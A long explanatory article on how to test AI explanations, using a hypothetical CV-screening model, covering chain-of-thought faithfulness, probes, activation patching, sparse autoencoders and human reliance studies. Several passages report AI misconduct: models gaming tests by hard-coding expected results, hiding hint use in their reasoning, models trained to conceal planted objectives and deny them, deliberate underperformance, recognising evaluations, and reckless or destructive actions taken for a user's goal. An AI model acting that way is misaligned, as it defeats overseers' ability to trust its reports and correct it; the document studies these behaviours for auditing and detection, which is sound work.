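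Language models that read the solutions were poor at finding those steps. The best one did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. Of the steps that the stronger trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in correct solutions. This may be because obvious mistakes are easier to spot than good ideas.

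A step with no measured importance may still be logically necessary. If a model always works out the same subtotal, stopping it just before that step makes no difference, because it will write the subtotal again. These experiments also used mathematics problems and mostly small models, so we can't tell from them how well a recruiter could identify the deciding step in a model's reasoning about a CV. But they are a good reason not to assume that the most sensible-looking sentence is the one that mattered.

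The same method exposes a weakness in the hint test. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its chains of thought contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that favoured one answer, only 15% did, and the model gave the hinted answer 95% of the time. In most cases, the hint had determined the answer before the reasoning began. A chain of thought that mentions the hint would pass the hint test even if none of its steps, including the mention itself, affected the answer.

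### Training models to reason faithfully

Ordinary training can make explanations less informative. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The training rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to follow the guess even when it was wrong, but seldom mentioned the guess in its reasoning.

They then tried four changes to the training, all meant to make the answer depend more on the reasoning and less directly on the question. In the most successful change, only the model's computations at the chain-of-thought tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. All four changes made the model mention the guess much more often, and the most successful one also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

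On other tasks, the training made shortcuts visible without preventing them. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them when the repaired programs passed tests the models could see. The models learned to write programs that stored the expected results instead of solving the problem, and only about 32% of the programs passed hidden tests. After ordinary training, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned this trick. After training with three of the four altered methods, it mentioned the trick much more often, but the models still used it.

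The most successful method also worked with hints that did not appear in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method on ordinary mathematics problems followed wrong hints about as often as one trained in the usual way. But its reasoning showed at least implicit signs of following a hint in about 90% of the cases where it did so. The usual training made such signs rarer over time.

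*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains models on examples in which the same question comes with different reasoning and a different answer, so that only the reasoning can indicate which answer to give. Other examples add misleading information to the question or remove it, but keep the reasoning and answer the same. When the trained model is in use, CASE also blocks the answer tokens from attending to the question. Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE improved faithfulness scores by an average of 37% relative to the strongest competing methods, with competitive accuracy.

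That result needs caution because two of the main measures, filler and early answering, give better scores when the answer depends on the chain of thought. The training aims to create that dependence. Blocking attention to the question also doesn't force all the information into words. The model computes its internal numbers for each reasoning token while it can still read the question, so those numbers can carry details that the text leaves out. A career break could still influence the reasoning of a screener trained this way, even if the screener wrote only about outdated skills.

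Training for faithfulness doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, at least in small models. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, accuracy rose in every set-up on a science dataset and hardly changed on average on a logic dataset. But a vendor who has trained a model to mention hints should test it on kinds of hint it hasn't seen, since it may have learned to mention only the kind used in training, such as hints from a professor.

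### Testing the screener's own sentence

The hypothetical employer can use the factor it already suspects instead of a made-up professor. It could take the CVs of 500 candidates the screener would invite, add a career break to each, and read the explanations wherever the recommendation changes to "reject". It should also run the original CVs a second time to allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

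Before reading the explanations, the employer has to decide what counts as mentioning the break. "No work since 2024" probably counts. "Does not show recent experience with payroll software" is harder to classify, because it could also describe someone who has been working in a different job. Two people should judge the explanations separately, without knowing which answer the employer hopes for, and then settle their disagreements.

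The employer should test the exact version of the model that it uses. To make models cheaper to run, companies often compress them by storing their numbers less precisely. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that this compression reduced the faithfulness of self-explanations by up to 3.9% on average, and by more in some cases. It also lowered by up to 8.5% people's ratings of how trustworthy and coherent the explanations were. A language model acting as judge didn't reliably reproduce those ratings, so an automatic check could miss the decline.

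Suppose adding a career break to CVs changes 100 of the screener's recommendations to "reject", while rerunning the original CVs changes hardly any. If only 12 of the 100 explanations mention the break, the employer should stop using the screener's explanations in rejection letters, however reasonable they sound. For the payroll applicant, the employer can instead report the result of its own test on her CV.

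## Testing explanations drawn from inside the model

If a career break changes the screener's output, it must also change the numbers the model computes along the way, even when the written explanation omits the break. A tester who can interpret those numbers might detect the break's effect. But internal evidence can mislead as easily as a well-written sentence, so it needs to be checked too.

### Three ways to read a model's activations

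A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token and computes a new list. A model can compute thousands of these numbers, called activations, per token at each layer, and none is labeled with what it represents.

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The employer in the invented example could run 2,000 past CVs through the screener and record the activations at one layer. It could then train a probe on the activations from 1,500 of the CVs to predict each applicant's gender, and test it on the other 500. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers produced a large catalogue of probe results between 2016 and 2019, testing whether they could read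 properties such as sentence length from a layer.

**Activation swapping**, which researchers usually call activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the screener gives the payroll applicant's CV a 0.90 probability of "reject", but only 0.30 when the employer replaces the career break with another payroll job. The tester runs the original CV again and, at one layer, overwrites the activations for the line about the break with those from the edited CV. If the probability falls to 0.45, the swap has removed most of the break's effect:

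share of the effect removed = (0.90 − 0.45) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.75

A probe and a swap both require the tester to decide in advance what to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** doesn't. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of patterns, called features:

activations ≈ strength of feature 1 × its pattern + strength of feature 2 × its pattern + …

Its training rewards a close match and discourages it from using many features at once, which is why it is called sparse. Researchers then read the texts in which each feature is strongest and give the feature a name, which is only a hypothesis about what it does. On the invented CVs, one feature might be strong for "career break", "maternity leave" and "travelling, 2019–2020", and a researcher might name it "employment gap".

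### Comparing a probe with random labels

A probe that predicts gender with 90% accuracy may have learned the task in its own training, so its accuracy doesn't establish that the screener has worked out each applicant's gender.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorisation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's grammatical category, such as noun or verb. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. The random categories played no part in ELMo's training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

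| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes appear equally accurate on the real task, but the second is almost as accurate at memorising random labels. The check can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points compared with 26.0).

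The employer could copy this by giving each first name a random label, so that every Anna has the same one. If the probe predicts gender with 90% accuracy and the random labels with 85%, the gap is only 5 points, and memorised names could account for most of the original result. Labelling each CV at random would be too easy a test, because no probe can predict a coin toss for a CV it hasn't seen. It would score about 50%, and the gap would be 40 points even if the probe had memorised names. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole sequences, and its control probes stayed at chance, as expected. That was reasonable for its artificial sequences, but on CVs it wouldn't detect memorised names.

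Other researchers have criticised the random-label check. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the random task always gives it the same label, so the task rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The score therefore depends partly on how well the model preserves each word's identity, not only on the probe. If the gap is small, the screener may still represent gender, but the 90% is poor evidence that it does, and the employer should try a simpler probe.

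### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A model that screens job candidates might represent gender, because first names and pronouns are so useful for predicting ordinary text, yet ignore it when recommending candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes in its review of earlier research that probes detect what a model encodes, not whether the model uses it. To find out whether the screening model uses gender, the employer has to change that information and see whether the recommendations change.

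The employer can start by swapping names and pronouns in the text. Other clues, such as a girls' school or a women's football team, are harder to edit. Removing the pattern that the probe relies on from the activations could, in principle, deal with all these clues at once. If this changes 60 of 1,000 recommendations, the employer needs to compare that result with the effect of removing a random pattern of the same size, as with highlights. If removing the random pattern changes 55, the 60 changes are little evidence that the recommendations depend on the probe's pattern in particular.

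If removing the pattern does not change the recommendations, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in another form. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that deleting a single direction, or pattern, does not test whether the model needs it. The tester should train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still predicts gender with 88% accuracy, the information is still there, and the unchanged recommendations do not show whether the model uses it.

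Redundancy causes similar trouble for activation swapping. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, adapted here to the screener. Suppose two internal parts, A and B, both record the career break, and the screener rejects the applicant if either of them does. As with a CV that mentions the break twice, removing only one doesn't change the decision. One tester could keep A, remove B, see the same rejection and report that A explains it, while another could do the reverse and report that B does. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple.

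A further experiment settles the question by forcing A to record "no break" in the intact model. If A alone were responsible, the screener would now invite her, but it still rejects her. The same test on B rules out B alone. Real models have far more than two parts, and researchers rarely know in advance which ones duplicate each other. Swaps can also activate routes that a model doesn't normally use, and small choices in how swaps are designed can change the result.

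### Running the method on a model that has learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the ones that would appear to respond by chance.

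An equivalent test for a language model is to replace its learned weights with random ones and run the same explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2018 and found that some maps of "important" pixels still looked plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects findings that probes, sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on a model's parts can all produce plausible explanations of random networks.

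It also reports new experiments with probes. The first used BERT to predict whether 1,000 sentences from film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In the second, probes predicted grammatical categories, and only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The third predicted the location of places from their names. A probe explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed the names, and about 38% after layers with random weights had processed them. By the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on the random ones.

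BERT may still represent sentiment despite these results. A word like "awful" is already informative when it enters the model, and some of that information remains after passing through random layers. Training therefore adds only the difference between the trained model's score and the random copies' scores. Comparing the trained model's score with guessing overstates what training added.

The invented employer could ask its vendor for copies of the screener with random weights, which need no training, and calculate:

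*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 20 copies matches the probe's 90%, *p* is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the gap also matters. If the random copies average 88%, the screener's training has added only 2 points, and most of the information about gender was already available from the words on the CV.

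Another weakness of sparse autoencoders is that the same activations can be split into features in many ways. For example, the pair (6, 4) is the sum of (6, 0) and (0, 4), and also of (5, 5) and (1, −1). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. A vendor who reports a close reconstruction has therefore not shown that the model uses the features the autoencoder found.

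### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. This means stating which question it answers, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. It also means reporting how uncertain the explanation is, comparing it with suitable random models, and listing any rival explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

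Some object that better methods will solve these problems without a new framework, but many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. People who object that a model really does run one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to find, still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals.

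The proposal is sensible and often takes little compute, since most of the checks don't involve retraining the model. It can't stop researchers from choosing a question that suits their favourite explanation, though it would require them to disclose the choice. It also isn't meant for exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with ideas. For the screener, "the swap removed 75% of the break's effect on this CV, and between 40% and 85% on 50 similar ones" would be a much better report than "we found the employment-gap feature".

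### Looking for a planted objective

A sound method is worth using only if it reveals faults that benchmark scores and conversation with the model don't. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model, as they did with shortcuts to test highlights, and asking people who haven't been told what the fault is to look for it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers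 also trained it never to admit to this aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Their access to the model and its training data varied. Three teams found the objective and identified the 52 errors. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one that was most active on training documents about reward models' errors. The researchers later put the same sentence into a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found these documents just as well, so the team's success does not show that evidence from inside the model was needed.

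The results were more favourable in another case, where the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text turned up only recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. A rejected applicant would want this kind of evidence, because it comes from testing what produced one odd output.

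Teams also got hints without reading any activations. When they started the model's answer with the opening of a fake private note, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and says the work doesn't establish whether internal methods help in practice. Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than those methods.

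### Internal tools against plain questioning

In a much larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's geopolitical interests, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess to it.

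An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful added tool had another AI write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text without a chat format. This tool raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Internal tools helped less, and only with some models. The easiest models to investigate had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the success rate with the text-continuation tool was 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, internal tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models often admitted to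 faults they didn't have.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in one case. With chat alone, the investigator recognised a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. After it saw features related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. But it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, two of which didn't read activations. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the planted behaviour of faking solutions to programming tests, but the investigator still failed to work out what was wrong.

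This only partly compares internal evidence with conversation, because the best conversational tools had a second AI writing their prompts. Without that help, they did no better than chat. The sparse autoencoder tool read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, which may not have triggered a behaviour that appears only in certain situations. A stronger investigator might also make better use of the same clues. Still, someone choosing tools today has no reason to expect internal tools to find more than conversational ones.

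Conversation also did well in an earlier Anthropic project. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But conversation can fail when a model deliberately underperforms. The UK's AI Security Institute had one team create models that did this while another tried to detect them, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that access to outputs alone was insufficient in that exercise. Internal methods are most worth trying on such models because the models are controlling their own output.

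### The argument over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training data. Partly for this reason, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They also described linear probes as very effective and needing little compute.

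Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also match sparse autoencoders at spotting poor-quality datasets and misleading correlations. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, allows that some future version of sparse autoencoders might be more useful than these methods.

Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* that the negative results mostly concern known concepts. If someone already knows what to look for, a probe trained on labelled examples should do better. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. By this argument, an employer worried about gender bias should train a probe, while one that doesn't know which traits its screener penalises should look through the autoencoder's features.

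The distinction is helpful, and the chocolate omelette fits it. But finding a misleading correlation is also discovery, and simpler methods did that equally well. *AuditBench* is a discovery task too, because the investigator doesn't know which behaviour to look for, and sparse autoencoders hardly helped there. The reply gives a reason why they might be useful to the employer, but it doesn't yet show that they would find more than a patient tester with many edited CVs.

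### What Anthropic's release documents record

Anthropic publishes system cards, which are long reports on tests and risks, with its major models. The cards show how a developer with full access to a model uses evidence from inside it. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had experimented with sparse autoencoder features and other internal methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

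By April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview had sections on measuring whether the model recognised evaluations without saying so, and on inhibiting the internal representations involved. Any benchmark score is misleading if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and the transcript won't show this unless the model mentions it. Suppressing the representations and repeating the test is a good way to find out whether that recognition changes the model's behaviour.

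*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, lists some of the features that Anthropic examined in Mythos Preview, including "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These names can be misleading, because a feature that is active in texts about guilt isn't evidence that the model feels guilty.

Internal evidence also appears in the summaries that most readers see. In June, when summarising the alignment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and cited its interpretability analyses immediately afterwards.

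Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was therefore based on models' behaviour, and internal evidence seems to have served mainly as a check on the other tests. That check may become more important because a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence when the model can control what it writes there, and the card ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at doing so.

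Companies that don't develop leading models use these methods too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 account in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes using probes built on sparse autoencoder features to detect personal information at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. This use is easier to justify than explaining a rejection, because Rakuten can check the detector against messages that people have labelled, so nobody has to trust that a feature's name is accurate.

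### A trial the employer could ask for

An employer that reaches its screener over the internet can't read the model's activations, so it depends on the vendor for any explanation drawn from them. Before paying for an internal explanation tool, the employer could ask the vendor to train ten copies of the screener, each with a different hidden preference, such as favouring applicants who row or marking down those who have moved house often. Two teams would then spend the same number of hours looking for the preferences. One team could only submit CVs and read the results, while the other could also use the internal tool.

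If the first team finds six of the ten preferences and the second finds seven, the tool has not justified its cost, and the employer should spend the money on more edited CVs. If the second team finds all ten, the tool is probably worth having. The employer should still edit actual CVs to confirm anything the tool finds in the real screener.

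## Testing explanations on the people who use them

An explanation can describe the screening model accurately without helping the recruiter who reads it. It can even do harm if it makes the recruiter more likely to accept a bad recommendation. The employer can find out whether explanations help only by comparing the decisions recruiters make with and without them.

### Trust and reliance

A recruiter who trusts the screener believes its recommendations are sound. Relying on it means acting on those recommendations, which a recruiter might do only because there are 200 CVs to get through by Friday. Overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, can therefore happen without much trust.

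Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in terms of a contract, which is something specific that a system is supposed to do. People trust a system to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't. A recruiter might trust the screener to read dates correctly but not to treat men and women equally. Without risk, there is no trust to measure, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task reveals very little.

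Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. Suppose recruiters who have used the invented screener for a week give it 4.2 out of 5 for trust. The employer then gives other recruiters a version that makes far more mistakes but has the same screens and equally fluent explanations. If they also give it 4.2, something other than accuracy is producing the trust, so the trust is unwarranted.

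Good explanations should raise trust in a reliable system and lower it in an unreliable one. A recruiter who learns from explanations that the screener mishandles career breaks will trust it less on those CVs and check them more carefully. A vendor who reports only that explanations "increased trust" has not shown that they work.

### What ratings miss

People can feel that an explanation helped them without deciding any better, so a survey of users can't replace an experiment, even though it costs much less. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid with one panel missing. The students chose an answer, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer after each step.

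The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence hardly changed (3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5). The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8% afterward.

Ratings sometimes agree with results. In two later experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the form of help that people rated highest also had the highest accuracy. The researchers knew this only because they also measured accuracy, so an employer that collects only ratings can't tell whether its own case resembles these two experiments or the first one.

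### Setting up a study

To test the screener's explanations, the hypothetical employer could divide its recruiters at random into five groups. All would judge the same CVs, but they would see different things alongside them:

- nothing else
- the screener's recommendation
- the recommendation and an explanation
- the recommendation and the evidence for it, such as the relevant lines of the CV and the advert
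- the recommendation and the screener's confidence, such as "72% likely to be right".

Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the explanation. The first group shows whether recruiters need the screener, and the last two show whether something simpler would work as well as an explanation.

The employer needs to know the right decision for each CV, and past recruiters' decisions are a poor guide to that. It could use CVs written to meet or miss the advert's requirements, as Castleman and colleagues did when testing language models. Some of the recommendations must be wrong, or the study can't measure whether recruiters catch mistakes. It is best to pick CVs the screener actually gets wrong, because its explanations of real mistakes may look different from invented ones.

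In the experiment with 181 recruiters described earlier, those given the more accurate AI seemed to pay less attention. A study in which 40% of the advice is wrong may therefore make recruiters more alert than they would be at work, and overstate how many mistakes they would catch there.

### Equal accuracy, half as many errors caught

Suppose the recruiters make yes-or-no decisions on 100 CVs, and the screener's advice is right on 80 of them. With advice alone, they follow 90% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right advice and reject 20% of the wrong advice.

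| Invented results | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

With advice alone, recruiters corrected 8 of the screener's mistakes but made 8 of their own by rejecting good advice. Recruiters who also saw explanations corrected 4 and made 4. Both groups were therefore exactly as accurate as someone who accepted every recommendation. Comparing only their accuracy would suggest that explanations made no difference, although they halved the number of errors caught.

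The general formula is:

correct decisions = right advice × share followed + wrong advice × share rejected

If recruiters behaved the same way with advice that was right on 90 of 100 CVs, explanations would appear to help, raising correct decisions from 85 to 87.5 on average. With advice right on only 60, explanations would appear to do harm, lowering correct decisions from 70 to 65. A vendor can therefore make explanations look useful by testing them with a very accurate system, even if they only make people agree with the system more often.

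Fok and Weld (2023) would judge a person's reliance on a system by whether the system was expected to do better than the person, not by how one case turned out. Their paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time using a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the system's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. It is still fair to compare groups of recruiters by how many wrong answers they accept, but a single accepted error is a poor reason to blame a recruiter.

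### Predicting what the system will do

A different kind of test measures whether explanations teach people how a system behaves. Simulatability is how well someone who has seen the explanations can predict the system's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) measured it in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and later with one. In a counterfactual test of the screener, a recruiter might read an explanation of why it rejected the payroll applicant, then predict its output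 for the same CV without the career break.

Hase and Bansal took several precautions that earlier studies had missed. In the forward test, they explained different examples from the ones they tested participants on, because some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer. They balanced the test inputs between cases the model got right and wrong, so participants couldn't score well just by solving the task themselves. They also made participants answer every question, so a method couldn't look good by working only on a few easy cases.

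Thirty-two undergraduates gave more than 2,100 responses about five explanation methods. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one input, improved their predictions by 11.3 percentage points on tables of facts about people's incomes. A method that points to similar known cases improved their counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. No method clearly helped on film reviews, where the largest gain was 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

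Even the two successes are uncertain. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance, and some of the improvement could come from seeing the examples twice. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. One method combined several kinds of explanation, and people rated it among the best, but it brought no clear improvement.

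Newer studies apply the same idea to language models' own explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual prediction to compare a model's self-written reasons with word scores turned into sentences.

A recruiter who can predict every output of the screener still needs to know when it is wrong. Jacovi and colleagues add that predicting single outputs can't show whether a promise about the whole system holds, such as that it rejects men and women at equal rates.

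### When a language model replaces the human predictor

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead. This assumes that the model uses the explanation rather than solving the task by itself, and that explanations that help a language model would also help a person.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found good reason to doubt the first assumption. On several datasets, their main predictor matched the explained model's output more than 70% of the time when it saw only the task description and the names of the possible answers, with no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. The explained model got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, the main predictor had to match at least 40% of the model's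 mistakes.

For three of the four language models that made predictions, adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly, whether the explanations were highlights, written reasons or based on internal concepts. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern. Explicitly telling the predictor that its job was to imitate another model generally worsened its score.

One remedy is to replace the names of the answers with labels such as "Class_1", so the predictor has to learn what they mean. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing which label is which. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted answer, such as "surgeon". It beat all the other concept-based explanations, although it gave no reason why the model chose that answer.

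They recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes, including an empty explanation of this kind for comparison, and using several predictors. This matters a great deal for the screener, because a language model that reads a weak CV and the advert can guess "reject" without any explanation. The interesting cases are those like the payroll applicant's, where the screener rejects someone who meets the requirements. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests both human and language-model predictors before and after they see explanations, which is better than assuming the two are interchangeable.

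Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, also found that on familiar tasks, knowledge of the task can earn a good score without a faithful explanation. They built a harder test using three game-playing models with different habits, including one that avoided attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation and derives five predictions about what the game-playing model would do if the situation changed. The researchers then run the game-playing model to see which predictions come true. Explanations scored 0.46 on average when a program had first checked each claim against the game-playing model's behaviour, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative.

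Running the explained model to check the predictions means that the score doesn't rely on the language model's judgment of whether they are correct. But the score measures whether the predictions drawn from the explanation are true, and a person might draw different ones.

### More agreement with good and bad advice

Many early studies reported that explanations improved decisions, but the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised. As the worked example shows, people can then improve just by agreeing with the AI more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants on three datasets.

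People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, a result researchers call complementary performance. Explanations did not increase this benefit, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a large language model in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They recruited 320 people online, each of whom made 20 decisions. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income. Participants saw predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

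Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four styles of advice. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower it, but found no clear evidence that they did. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and had less effect on reliance than the neutral ones, possibly because participants found them unconvincing.

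In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which may be why extra reliance didn't raise accuracy. The employer therefore can't solve the problem just by asking its vendor for a neutral tone.

### Puzzles and law-school questions

The effect of an explanation can depend on the task. In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard visual puzzles each and divided them into five groups of 20. Unaided students got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI's answer got 53.5%. Adding a written explanation gave 57.0%, and adding a heatmap of the picture gave 55.0%. Adding the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer gave 60.5%, about the same as the AI itself, which got six of the ten puzzles right.

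The groups differed more in error recovery, the share of cases in which a student chose the right answer after the AI had given a wrong one. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong AI answers. Students recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%) with written explanations and in 30 of 80 (37.5%) with probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues first concluded that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes, and that probabilities worked significantly better. But the differences in error recovery, taken together, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .055). They now say that none of the additions was significantly better than the AI's answer alone on these puzzles, and that no form of help was best on every task. This reading is fairer, but the result justifies a larger study, because groups of 20 are small enough to miss a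 real difference.

The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. Another 80 students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six of them.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
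| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations helped students whether the advice was right or wrong, and students who saw them did much better than the AI did alone. They can't have been agreeing blindly, since that would have given them a score of 60%. The study had no unaided group, so it is unclear how well these students would have done by themselves.

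Probabilities were of little use on these questions because the AI often assigned very high ones to wrong answers. A confidence figure helps people find mistakes only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong, and an employer can check that before showing the figure to anyone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations help more with verbal problems than with visual ones. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the models and the quality of the explanations. The participants were students with science or technical backgrounds. They earned money for every correct answer, which gave them more reason to study an explanation closely than recruiters with a daily quota have.

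### Giving people the evidence

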